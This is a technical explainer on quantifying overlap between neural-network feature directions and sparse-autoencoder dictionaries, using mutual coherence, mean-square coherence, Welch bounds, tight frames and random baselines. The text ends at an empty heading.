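# Measuring incoherence between feature directions and subspaces: mutual coherence, principal angles and Welch bounds

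## Background: features as directions and the interference between them

Vectors are incoherent when they are close to perpendicular. This matters for neural networks because they seem to represent concepts as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are concepts. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one concept off the network also picks up traces of others. Researchers measure this overlap with mutual coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different directions, and with principal angles, which extend the comparison to planes and larger subspaces. They compare the results with Welch bounds, which set a lower limit on the overlap among a given number of vectors in a given number of dimensions.

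### Activations as sums of directions

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of d numbers, one per neuron, which together form the activation vector h. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents: the text is French, or it mentions a dog. Under the linear representation hypothesis each feature i has a direction w_i in the d-dimensional activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value x_i of its feature on that input:

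h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx

Here n is the number of features and W is the d × n matrix with the feature directions as its columns. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that only this last step is linear. A network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is French, and the hypothesis concerns how the activations represent the result. It remains a hypothesis with known exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite language-model concepts that spread over several dimensions or vary along curves, which a single direction cannot fully represent.

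If all the feature directions were orthogonal unit vectors, reading feature i would only require taking the inner product of h with w_i, which would equal x_i. But a d-dimensional space contains at most d mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors, because such vectors are linearly independent. To see this, suppose a weighted sum of them equals zero. Taking the inner product of the sum with any one of the vectors removes every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero.

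When n exceeds d, at least one pair of directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues note that the counting argument shows only this. For example, four directions in three dimensions could be three perpendicular ones and a fourth opposite to the first, which leaves two of the four perpendicular to all the others. The amount of overlap and how it spreads over the pairs have to be measured. The ratio n/d, or load, is probably far above 1 in real layers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, compares thousands of dimensions per layer with millions of concepts.

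### Signal and interference

To get the value of feature i back out of h, a linear readout takes the inner product of h with some vector v_i. Substituting the sum for h splits the result in two:

v_i·h = (v_i·w_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j) x_j

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference, which is the contribution of every other active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to v_i. Shi and colleagues add a third term for any part of h that the features leave unexplained. A readout is tied if it uses the feature directions themselves (v_i = w_i) and separate if it uses other vectors. With a tied readout and unit-length directions, the signal is x_i and the coefficients in the interference are the cosines between feature directions.

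*Math for AI safety* gives an example with five unit directions in the plane that form a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. If feature 1 and one of its neighbours are both active at value 1, the tied reading of feature 1 is 1.31. Interference can also be negative. If the second active feature is instead one of the two that are 144° from feature 1, with a cosine of −0.81, the reading is 0.19.

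The Gram matrix WᵀW holds all these inner products, with w_i·w_j in row i and column j. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths, and its off-diagonal entries are the interference coefficients of the tied readout, because Wᵀh = WᵀWx. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls this matrix the "interference matrix", a name that fits only the tied readout. If the readout vectors are instead the columns of a separate matrix V, the interference coefficients are the off-diagonal entries of VᵀW, so two readouts of the same layer can have quite different interference.

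### Three directions in a plane

The smallest symmetrical case has three features in two dimensions. Place three unit vectors at 120° to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Every pair has cosine −1/2, so the Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Suppose the feature values are nonnegative and the readout is tied and followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Four inputs give the following results.

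| Feature values | Linear readings WᵀWx | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the readout is exact however strong the feature is, as Shi and colleagues show. Because the directions overlap, a feature with value 1 still produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the two absent features, but the ReLU sets both readings to zero. This depends on the features being nonnegative. A value of −1 on the first feature would give readings of (−1, 0.5, 0.5), and the ReLU would then set the active feature's reading to zero and leave 0.5 on each of the two absent features.

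When two features are active, the tied readout halves their values if they are equal, and misses the weaker feature entirely if it is less than half as strong as the other. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, observe that as long as at most two of the three nonnegative features are active, each activation vector comes from only one set of feature values. A better readout can therefore recover those values. One such readout subtracts the lowest of the three linear readings from all three and multiplies the results by 2/3. It turns the readings in the third row of the table, (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), into (1, 0.4, 0).

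In the last row, the three vectors sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation vector as an input with none, and no readout can distinguish the two. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues interpret the features as red, green and blue, so a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point in the plane.

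The directions, and therefore the Gram matrix, were the same in every row. Overlap depends only on the directions, but the harm it causes also depends on which features are active together and on the readout.

### Sparsity and superposition

Features are sparse when each is active on only a few inputs, and sparsity makes overlap between their directions tolerable. Suppose each of the three features above is active independently with probability p. Two or more are then active together with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is half of all inputs at p = 1/2, but only 0.03% at p = 0.01, or about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature. The ReLU readout makes no mistake when at most one feature is active.

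Sparsity helps much less without the nonlinearity. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-or-off features that share a single dimension, one pointing up and one down. A ReLU readout leaves a share p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which vanishes as the features become rare. The best linear readout leaves half of it unexplained at every p. Elhage and colleagues found the same contrast in the training loss of their toy models, which are small networks that compress n synthetic features into d dimensions and are trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a constant offset for each feature. Without the ReLU, the loss penalizes every squared inner product between directions, whether the inner product is positive or negative. With the ReLU, negative inner products add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active. A slightly negative b makes small positive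 ones harmless too, though it also shrinks the true signal a little.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that the same overlap can also cause a higher loss for a frequent feature than for a rare one, because the frequent feature interferes with others on more inputs. Interference may even help when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which words occur in passages of text. They found directions arranged so that the presence of "December" increased the reading for "Christmas". That overlap carries information because the two words often appear in the same passage.

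Superposition means representing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. The recoverability requirement comes from Prieto and colleagues, who ask that a single decoder reproduce every feature in the set to within a stated share of its variance. Without this requirement, a thousand arbitrary directions in a plane would count as superposition. The three vectors at 120° meet it if their features are rarely active together, but not if all three are usually active at once. Prieto and colleagues do not require more features than dimensions, so by their wording two overlapping directions could count even in a layer with dimensions to spare. The narrower definition, which does require more features than dimensions, is the one relevant to capacity.

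In formulas, "sparsity" can have opposite meanings. Elhage and colleagues use it for the probability that a feature is zero, so a higher number means sparser features. In signal processing it is the number of nonzero entries in x, so a sparser vector has a smaller sparsity, an oddity that Ivanitskiy and colleagues regret. Using the active count k, the number of features that are nonzero on one input, avoids the confusion. If each of n features is active with probability p, then k averages pn.

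### Overlapping directions and mixed neurons

Interpretability researchers introduced superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the two neuron axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so a tied readout still returns both values exactly.

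A rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, so (Rw_i)·(Rw_j) = w_iᵀRᵀRw_j = w_i·w_j, and the Gram matrix is unchanged. Rotating the feature directions can change which features each neuron responds to without changing how much the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also report work by Lecomte and others in which random initialisation and a sparsity-inducing penalty together produced polysemantic neurons, even in layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore poor evidence of superposition, and overlap has to be measured from the feature directions.

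### Sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries

In a toy model the columns of W are there to inspect. For a trained language model nobody has the list, and the most common way to estimate it is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network, trained separately on activations collected from the large one, with an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector h into a much longer list f of estimated feature values, using a nonlinearity σ that sets most of them to zero. The decoder reconstructs the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Training penalises both reconstruction error and active entries in f. The columns of W_dec, scaled to unit length, form the dictionary and serve as the feature directions w_i. The rows of W_enc are the readout vectors, which generally differ from the dictionary because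 training does not force them to match.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 dictionary entries and a target of 80 or 160 active on each token. At the smallest setting, about half a percent of the dictionary is active on each token, and the Gram matrix covers about 134 million distinct pairs of dictionary entries to compare. These entries are only estimates of the network's features. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE may split one feature into several entries. Overlap between those entries would then reflect how the SAE divided the feature and could reveal little about the network.

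### Origins in signal processing

The vocabulary of coherence predates its use on neural networks and arose from a problem in representing signals, which Tropp (2004) describes in *Greed is Good*. A signal that mixes sharp clicks with steady tones has no short description in clicks alone or tones alone, so engineers put both kinds of elementary signal into one redundant dictionary and looked for the combination with the fewest terms. A redundant dictionary gives every signal infinitely many representations, and whether an algorithm can find the shortest one depends on how similar the dictionary's entries are. Tropp credits Mallat and Zhang with introducing coherence as a rough indicator for one such algorithm, and Donoho and Huo with the first theory. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, extended the theory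 from pairs of orthogonal bases to general dictionaries. SAEs come from a related line of work. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, trace them to the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field proposed in 1996 with sensory systems in mind. Sparse coding typically searches for a new combination for every input, while a standard SAE makes its estimate in one pass.

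These ideas reached interpretability mainly through the toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. They recognised that their set-up was closely related to compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse vectors from few measurements, and listed differences between the two. Compressed sensing can run a full optimisation to recover each vector, while their toy model has only a single layer. Compressed sensing also requires an incoherent measurement matrix from the start, but the toy model learns its own and may drop unimportant features to make room for others. Theorems from signal processing therefore apply to a network only to the extent that its directions and readout meet the theorems' conditions.

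## Computing pairwise overlap: mutual coherence and mean-square coherence

To measure how much a set of feature directions overlap, start from the matrix W that has them as columns and take these steps:

1. Choose the matrix, and check which way round the software stores it.
2. Scale every column to unit length.
3. Decide whether to remove an offset that all the vectors share, which is called centring.
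4. Find dead and duplicate columns, and remove them or report them separately.
5. Compute the cosine between every two different columns.
6. Report the largest absolute cosine, the mean squared cosine and the distribution.

### The maximum and the mean square

Once the columns have unit length, the cosine between directions i and j is simply w_i·w_j. Mutual coherence is the largest absolute value among these cosines:

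μ = max_{i≠j} |w_i·w_j|

Mean-square coherence is the average of their squares over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

mean square = Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² / (n(n − 1))

For the five directions of a regular pentagon, the absolute cosines are 0.309 at 72° and 0.809 at 144°, so μ = 0.809. Of the 20 ordered pairs, ten have a squared cosine of 0.095 and ten have 0.655. The squares sum to 7.5, so the mean square is 7.5/20 = 0.375. This equals the Welch bound, the lowest mean square that five directions in a plane can have.

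The names vary between papers. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (Sigg, Dikk and Buhmann, 2012) calls the maximum "self-coherence" and writes it as μ. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses μ for the mean square, which it calls "mean self-coherence". Comparing two papers therefore requires checking their formulas. In a layer with 2,000 dimensions and many more features than that, a mean square of 0.001 is ordinary, but a maximum of 0.001 is impossible. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a third summary, the mean absolute cosine, to detect SAEs that mix several features into one direction. The mean absolute cosine for the pentagon is 0.559.

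Guarantees about recovering feature values need the maximum overlap, because they must hold for the worst combination of features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives low mutual coherence as one condition under which sparse feature values can be recovered uniquely from noisy activations. The mean-square overlap determines the average interference. Suppose k randomly chosen features are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ². A calculation by Miller and colleagues then implies that the squared interference in a tied reading averages about kσ² times the mean-square overlap. With 20 active features of variance 1 and a mean-square overlap of 0.0004, the average squared interference is about 0.008, so a typical error is about 0.09. SAE activations are never negative, so their mean is not zero and this estimate may be fairly inaccurate for them.

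### What each number hides

If a dictionary has 65,536 directions whose cosines are typically about 0.02 in size, their mean square is about 0.0004. If one pair has a cosine of 0.99 instead, μ becomes 0.99, but the mean square rises by only 0.98 divided by 2.1 billion pairs, or about a millionth of its value. A μ of 0.99 can therefore come from a dictionary with one near-duplicate pair or from one with a million. Sigg and colleagues warn that the maximum can mislead when most inner products are small, and also look at the whole distribution.

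The mean square can fail to reveal duplicates even when there are many. Four directions in the plane at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° have a mean square of 1/3, and so do two perpendicular directions that each appear twice, but μ is 0.71 for the first set and 1 for the second. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes the general point with a set made of several copies of one orthonormal basis. The mean square is then as low as it can be for that number of directions, yet no readout can distinguish a feature from its copy.

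The mean square limits how many pairs can overlap strongly. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the share of pairs with an absolute cosine of at least τ is at most the mean square divided by τ². With a mean square of 0.0004 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 0.16% of pairs. In a dictionary of 65,536 directions, this allows up to 3.4 million pairs, or an average of about 105 partners per direction, so it is better to count the overlapping pairs directly.

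Neither number depends on which features are active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) shows histograms of all the inner products in its dictionaries and notes that closely aligned features do little harm if they never fire on the same input.

### Choosing and scaling the columns

For an SAE, the feature directions usually come from the decoder matrix. Software often stores this matrix with one direction per row instead of one per column, which is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published code scales rows. The Gram matrix should be n × n with ones on the diagonal. If it is d × d, it contains overlaps between neurons instead of features.

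If the columns aren't scaled to unit length, their inner products depend on length as well as angle. Two columns of lengths 3 and 4 with a cosine of 0.1 have an inner product of 1.2, which is larger than any cosine can be. Two identical columns of length 0.2 have an inner product of only 0.04, so they look almost orthogonal. The mistake is visible on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where the entries differ from 1. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) avoids the problem by dividing by both lengths in its definition of incoherence.

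Suvorikova and colleagues divide each column of an SAE by its length and multiply that column's activations by that length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Other measures of overlap also need to account for column length. Borobia and colleagues found that shrinking a few columns of a random matrix, without changing their directions, changed the leverage-based score they used by more than the gap between any trained dictionary and its random control.

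### Signed and absolute cosines

The 144° pairs in the pentagon have a cosine of −0.809, so code that omits the absolute value would return the largest signed cosine, 0.309, for μ instead of 0.809. Averaging signed cosines is even less informative, because positive and negative values cancel. The pentagon's average is −0.25, although every pair overlaps.

The sign is still worth keeping, because two opposite directions and two identical ones both have an absolute cosine of 1. A ReLU readout can remove the interference between opposite features but not between identical ones. A latent is one entry of an SAE, with its own encoder and decoder vectors. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports the signed cosine of largest magnitude for each latent. This reveals antipodal pairs, in which the two encoder vectors have a cosine close to −1 and so do the two decoder vectors. *Archetypal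 SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the maximum absolute cosine and separately measures "negative interference", which multiplies each negative inner product by how strongly the two latents fire together.

### Shared offsets and centring

If all the vectors contain the same large component, every cosine between them is high, even if they differ in other ways. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) demonstrated this on the SAEs of Fel and colleagues, which build each dictionary entry as a weighted average of the centres of clusters of similar activations. Because the mean activation is well away from zero, the cluster centres share a large component and all lie in a narrow cone from the origin.

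| Cluster centres from | Mean cosine before centring | Mean cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, a language model, layer 6 | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DINOv2, a vision model | 0.298 | −0.001 |

Centring here means subtracting the mean activation before clustering. In Pythia's 768-dimensional layer, a mean cosine of 0.362 implies a mean squared cosine of at least 0.362² = 0.131, about a hundred times the value for random directions. Fel and colleagues wrote that they had standardised their activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found neither centring nor standardisation in the public code.

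These figures describe the cluster centres used as starting points for a dictionary, in one layer of a language model and on one class of images. They do not show that trained decoder columns share an offset of this size. Centring almost automatically produces the near-zero mean cosines, because they are signed averages, and individual cosines could still be large.

Brzozowski and Chung advise subtracting the mean and doing nothing else. Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which changes the angles in a way that depends on the coordinates the model happens to store its activations in.

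Whether to centre vectors depends on what they represent. A cluster centre is a position, so its angle to another centre depends on where the origin is. A decoder column is a change that the SAE adds to the activation, so moving the origin does not affect it. It therefore makes sense to centre the activations before clustering them or training an SAE, but not to centre the trained decoder columns. Subtracting their average would produce different directions that no longer reconstruct the activations.

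A component shared by decoder columns is real overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyse latents that each mix an amount γ_i of one common feature into an otherwise orthogonal direction, and find that the cosine between latents i and j is γ_iγ_j. If every γ_i is 0.6, every cosine is 0.36, about the same as for the uncentred Pythia clusters. In their toy models, this mixing appeared when they allowed the SAE too few active latents.

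To check for a shared component, add up all the unit columns. The squared length of the sum equals n plus all the signed cosines over ordered pairs, so

mean signed cosine = (‖Σ_i w_i‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

A value well above zero is a warning sign. Artificial dictionaries are useful for testing the code. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions by combining an independent part with a shared part, and uses a parameter to set their expected coherence anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

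### Dead and duplicate columns

A dead latent never fires on the data, but its decoder column still has a direction. Borobia and colleagues point out that these columns change the measured geometry but not what the model computes, so two SAEs that behave identically can get different scores. They left the problem unresolved because they worked from decoder matrices alone, and finding dead latents requires activations.

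Two near-duplicate dead columns can determine μ even though they cause no interference. Dead columns can also dominate the average. If a third of the latents are dead, 56% of all pairs include at least one of them. The remedy is to compute every number with and without the dead columns, and to state how many there were and on how much data, since a latent that does not fire on a thousand tokens may fire somewhere in a million. Miller and colleagues evaluate overlap only on latents that fire at least once in their test set.

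A softer alternative is to weight each pair by how much its latents are used. Suvorikova and colleagues give latent i a weight p_i, its share of the total mean squared activation, and calculate

Σ_{i≠j} p_i p_j (w_i·w_j)² = ‖W diag(p) Wᵀ‖_F² − Σ_i p_i²

where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of weights and ‖·‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by 1 − Σ_i p_i² turns the result into a weighted average. Dead latents then count for nothing and rare ones for little, although the weights still ignore whether two latents fire together.

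Duplicates among live latents need more caution, because they may reflect how the SAE split a feature. In an idealised model of such a split, Suvorikova and colleagues give several latents exactly the same direction but have each fire on a separate share of the inputs, so the latents never interfere with one another even though μ = 1. Deleting the copies would reveal the next-largest overlap but hide the split, so it is best to report μ with and without the copies, along with the number of pairs whose overlap exceeds a stated threshold such as 0.9.

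### Computing two billion cosines

A dictionary of 65,536 directions has 65,536 × 65,535 / 2, or about 2.1 billion, distinct pairs. Its full Gram matrix would take 17 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's published code builds the whole matrix and then selects the entries above the diagonal, which is fine for small dictionaries.

A large matrix can be processed in blocks. For example, 65,536 columns can be split into 16 blocks of 4,096, which gives 136 pairs of blocks, counting each block paired with itself. The product of each pair takes only 67 megabytes. For each product, the program ignores the entries that compare a column with itself, updates the running maximum and discards the rest. The same pass can fill a histogram, record each direction's closest partner and list the pairs above the threshold. The mean absolute cosine also needs this full pass.

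The sum of squares needs much less work. The trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

‖WᵀW‖_F² = tr(WᵀWWᵀW) = tr(WWᵀWWᵀ) = ‖WWᵀ‖_F²

The matrix WWᵀ is only d × d, which for d = 2,048 means 4 million entries instead of 4 billion. The n diagonal entries of WᵀW each contribute 1 to the total, and subtracting them gives

mean square = (‖WWᵀ‖_F² − n) / (n(n − 1))

For the pentagon, WWᵀ has 2.5 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. Its squared entries sum to 12.5, and (12.5 − 5)/20 = 0.375, as before. The subtraction assumes that every column has length 1, so any all-zero column must be removed before this step. Suvorikova and colleagues write the same formula with the sum of the fourth powers of W's singular values in place of ‖WWᵀ‖_F².

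Sampling latents also saves computation. It estimates the mean square well but would usually miss the maximum. For their SAE with 65,536 latents, Miller and colleagues drew 1,024 active latents at random, summed the squared overlaps among them, and repeated this 100 times. If all 65,536 latents were active, a given near-duplicate pair would fall in the same subset about once in 4,096 draws, so 100 draws would have a 2.4% chance of including it.

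## Comparing a measurement with the Welch bound and with random directions

Judging a measured overlap requires both the lowest value that n unit vectors in d dimensions can have and the value for n random directions in the same space. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible mean-square coherence is 0.00042 and random vectors give 0.00043, so a measured value of 0.00043 does not show that the directions are less coherent than random ones.

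The lowest values come from the Welch bounds. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009), Welch derived them in 1974 to find out how distinct the signals in a shared communication system could be. *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2014) credits Rankin with an earlier statement for real vectors, which is why Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the best-known Welch bound the Welch–Rankin bound.

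### Deriving the bound

The derivation uses only the facts that the Gram matrix WᵀW of n unit vectors has trace n and rank at most d.

1. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the trace is n. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. W has only d rows, so WᵀW has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. None is negative, because xᵀWᵀWx is the squared length of Wx.
3. The squared entries of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If at most d numbers add up to n, their squares have the smallest sum when all d of them equal n/d. The squared entries therefore sum to at least d(n/d)² = n²/d.
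4. The diagonal accounts for n of this sum, which leaves at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d for the overlaps between different directions.
5. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

mean square ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

6. The largest squared cosine is at least as large as the average one, so

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The first inequality gives the lower bound on the mean square, and the right-hand side of the second is the Welch value. When n is at most d, the directions can all be perpendicular, so the lowest possible value of both measures is zero.

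Dividing the n(n − d)/d in step 4 by n gives n/d − 1. So the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others sum, on average over the directions, to at least the load, n/d, minus one. In the pentagon the load is 2.5, and each direction's squared overlaps sum to 1.5.

The relevant dimension is the number of dimensions the directions span. If all 65,536 directions lay in a 1,000-dimensional subspace of the 2,304-dimensional layer, the floor would be 0.00098 instead of 0.00042. A dictionary can therefore be far above the floor for the whole layer and still be spread as evenly as possible over the subspace it spans. The singular values of W show whether this is so.

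### Tight frames and equiangular tight frames

Step 3 holds with equality when WWᵀ has d equal eigenvalues, which means WWᵀ = (n/d)I. Unit vectors with this property form a tight frame. They cover every direction of the space equally: for any unit vector u, the squared inner products with all n of them add up to n/d. A proof by Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, implies an exact formula for the distance from the floor:

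mean square − floor = ‖WWᵀ − (n/d)I‖_F² / (n(n − 1))

A mean square above the floor therefore measures only how unevenly the directions cover the space. The singular values of W show this unevenness in more detail. Sigg and colleagues used them to judge dictionaries of 1,000 directions in 160 dimensions. They plotted the singular values of each trained dictionary against a flat line at 2.5, because all 160 singular values of a tight frame that size equal √(1000/160) = 2.5.

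Reaching the bound on μ also requires equality in step 6, which means the largest squared cosine must equal the average. Every pair then has the same absolute cosine, and the vectors form an equiangular tight frame (ETF). For example, the three vectors at 120° have a common absolute cosine of 1/2, which equals the Welch value √(1/(2 × 2)). Several copies of one orthonormal basis form a tight frame but not an ETF. In communications papers, tight frames are called "Welch bound equality" sets and ETFs "maximum Welch bound equality" sets, so a claim that a set meets the Welch bound may refer to either.

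### How many directions an ETF can have

Real ETFs cannot have more than d(d + 1)/2 directions, a limit that *Sum-of-Squares Optimization and the Sparsity Structure of Equiangular Tight Frames* (2019) calls the Gerzon bound. The proof represents each direction w_i by the symmetric d × d matrix w_iw_iᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices, which is the sum of their entrywise products, equals (w_i·w_j)². In an ETF with common absolute cosine α below 1, this is 1 for a matrix with itself and α² for two different matrices. The n × n matrix of these inner products therefore has only positive eigenvalues, so the n matrices w_iw_iᵀ are linearly independent. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so at most that many such matrices can be linearly independent.

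A similar argument gives a stronger bound for larger sets. Subtract I/d from each matrix, so that its trace becomes zero. The inner products become (w_i·w_j)² − 1/d, and the matrices now lie in a space with one dimension fewer. In a space of D dimensions, at most D + 1 vectors can all have negative inner products with one another. If n exceeds d(d + 1)/2, at least one pair must therefore have (w_i·w_j)² ≥ 1/d, so

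μ ≥ 1/√d

*Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* lists this as the orthoplex bound. The four directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° meet it, with μ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The difference from the Welch value matters mainly in small spaces, because the Welch value approaches 1/√d as n grows.

Even below the limit, real ETFs exist only for some sizes. Apart from orthonormal bases, sets with n = d + 1 and sets with n = 2d, Fickus and Mixon give the condition that

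√(d(n − 1)/(n − d)) and √((n − d)(n − 1)/d)

must both be odd integers. The first of these is 1 divided by the Welch value. The condition holds for 28 directions in 7 dimensions, where every absolute cosine is 1/3, and for 276 directions in 23 dimensions, where every one is 1/5. Both of these ETFs exist and have the maximum number of directions. In 47 dimensions the maximum would be 1,128 directions, which also satisfy the condition, but mathematicians have proved that no such ETF exists.

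For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the first root is 48.87, which is not an integer, so no real ETF of this size exists. The root is strictly between 48 and 49 for every n above 57,006, so no larger real ETF exists in 2,304 dimensions either, although the general limit allows up to 2,655,360 directions.

Some arrangement still has the smallest possible μ at every size. *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* (Strohmer and Heath, 2003) calls such an arrangement a Grassmannian frame. When it is not an ETF, its μ is higher than the Welch value, and both the arrangement and its μ are usually hard to find. Tables of complex ETFs don't help with network activations, which are real. Complex ETFs can have up to d² directions, a higher limit than for real ETFs.

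### Higher-order Welch bounds

Welch's full result is a family of bounds, one for each whole number s from 1 upwards. To derive the others, raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power s. The diagonal entries remain 1, so the trace is still n, but the rank can now be as large as C(d + s − 1, s), the number of ways to choose s of the d coordinates with repetition. For s = 2 this is d(d + 1)/2. The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives

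Σ_{i,j} |w_i·w_j|^{2s} ≥ n² / C(d + s − 1, s)

μ^{2s} ≥ (1/(n − 1)) · (n / C(d + s − 1, s) − 1)

The case s = 1 is the bound derived above. Higher powers give more weight to the largest cosines, so their bounds on μ can be tighter, but only for very large sets. Datta and colleagues point out that a bound gives no information unless n exceeds C(d + s − 1, s), because up to that size the diagonal entries alone satisfy the first inequality. In 2,304 dimensions, the bound for s = 2 gives no information until there are more than 2,655,360 directions, and it is tighter than the first bound only when n exceeds d², or about 5.3 million. Miller and colleagues state the whole family of bounds in connection with an SAE that has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, but only the first bound restricts a dictionary of that size.

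Welch's argument also covers complex vectors, so its bounds are weaker than necessary for real ones. *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere* (2016) sharpens the higher-order bounds for real vectors. For seven unit vectors in the plane, it raises the lower limit on the sum of the sixth powers of the cosines from 12.25 to 15.3125, which an earlier numerical search had already reached. With s = 2, the sharpened bound replaces d(d + 1)/2 with d(d + 2)/3 and exceeds the first Welch bound once n passes d(d + 1)/2, the maximum size of a real ETF. At d = 2,304 it gives no information below about 1.8 million directions, so it does not help with dictionaries of ordinary size either.

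### The pentagon against the bounds

The pentagon's mean square equals the floor, (5 − 2)/(2 × 4) = 0.375, because its directions form a tight frame. The square root of 0.375 is 0.612, but the pentagon's μ is 0.809, about a third higher.

No other arrangement does better. An ETF in the plane has at most three directions, so five cannot reach the Welch value. The bound 1/√d raises the lower limit to 0.707, which is still below the true minimum. The absolute cosine depends only on the lines through the directions, and five lines through one point divide 180° into five gaps. At least one gap is 36° or less, so at least one pair has an absolute cosine of cos 36° ≈ 0.809 or more.

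The pentagon therefore has both the lowest possible mean square and the lowest possible μ for its size, although its μ is well above the Welch value. A measured μ can exceed the Welch value because the arrangement is poor or because no arrangement can reach the bound.

### What random directions give

Scaling a vector of d independent standard normal numbers to unit length gives a random direction, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same expected value, so each has expected value 1/d. The expected mean squared cosine over all pairs is therefore exactly 1/d, whatever the number of directions.

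The floor equals (1/d) × (n − d)/(n − 1), which is lower than the random value by a fraction (d − 1)/(n − 1), or roughly d/n. The mean-square overlap of a tight frame is therefore about half that of random directions when there are twice as many directions as dimensions, but only 3.5% lower when there are 28 times as many.

Miller and colleagues illustrated a low load of 1.5 with small dictionaries of 12 directions in 8 dimensions. At this size, the floor for the mean square is 0.045 and the random average is 0.125. Their random dictionary had a mean square of 0.138. A dictionary made of an orthonormal basis plus four directions, each a combination of two basis vectors, had 0.071. At this load, the mean square clearly separates a deliberate arrangement from a random one.

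*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the distribution of the cosine ρ between two random directions in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to (1 − ρ²)^((d − 3)/2), which in high dimensions is nearly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. In 2,304 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.0208, so a typical angle is within about 1.2° of a right angle.

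They also show that the cosines of any two different pairs are independent, even if the pairs share a direction. It follows that the standard deviation of the mean square across random dictionaries is about 2/n of its value, or 0.003% for 65,536 directions. A trained dictionary of that size with a mean square 1% above 1/d would be more than 300 standard deviations from random, although its average interference would be practically the same. The ratio of the mean square to 1/d is therefore more informative than a significance test.

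### The largest cosine among random directions

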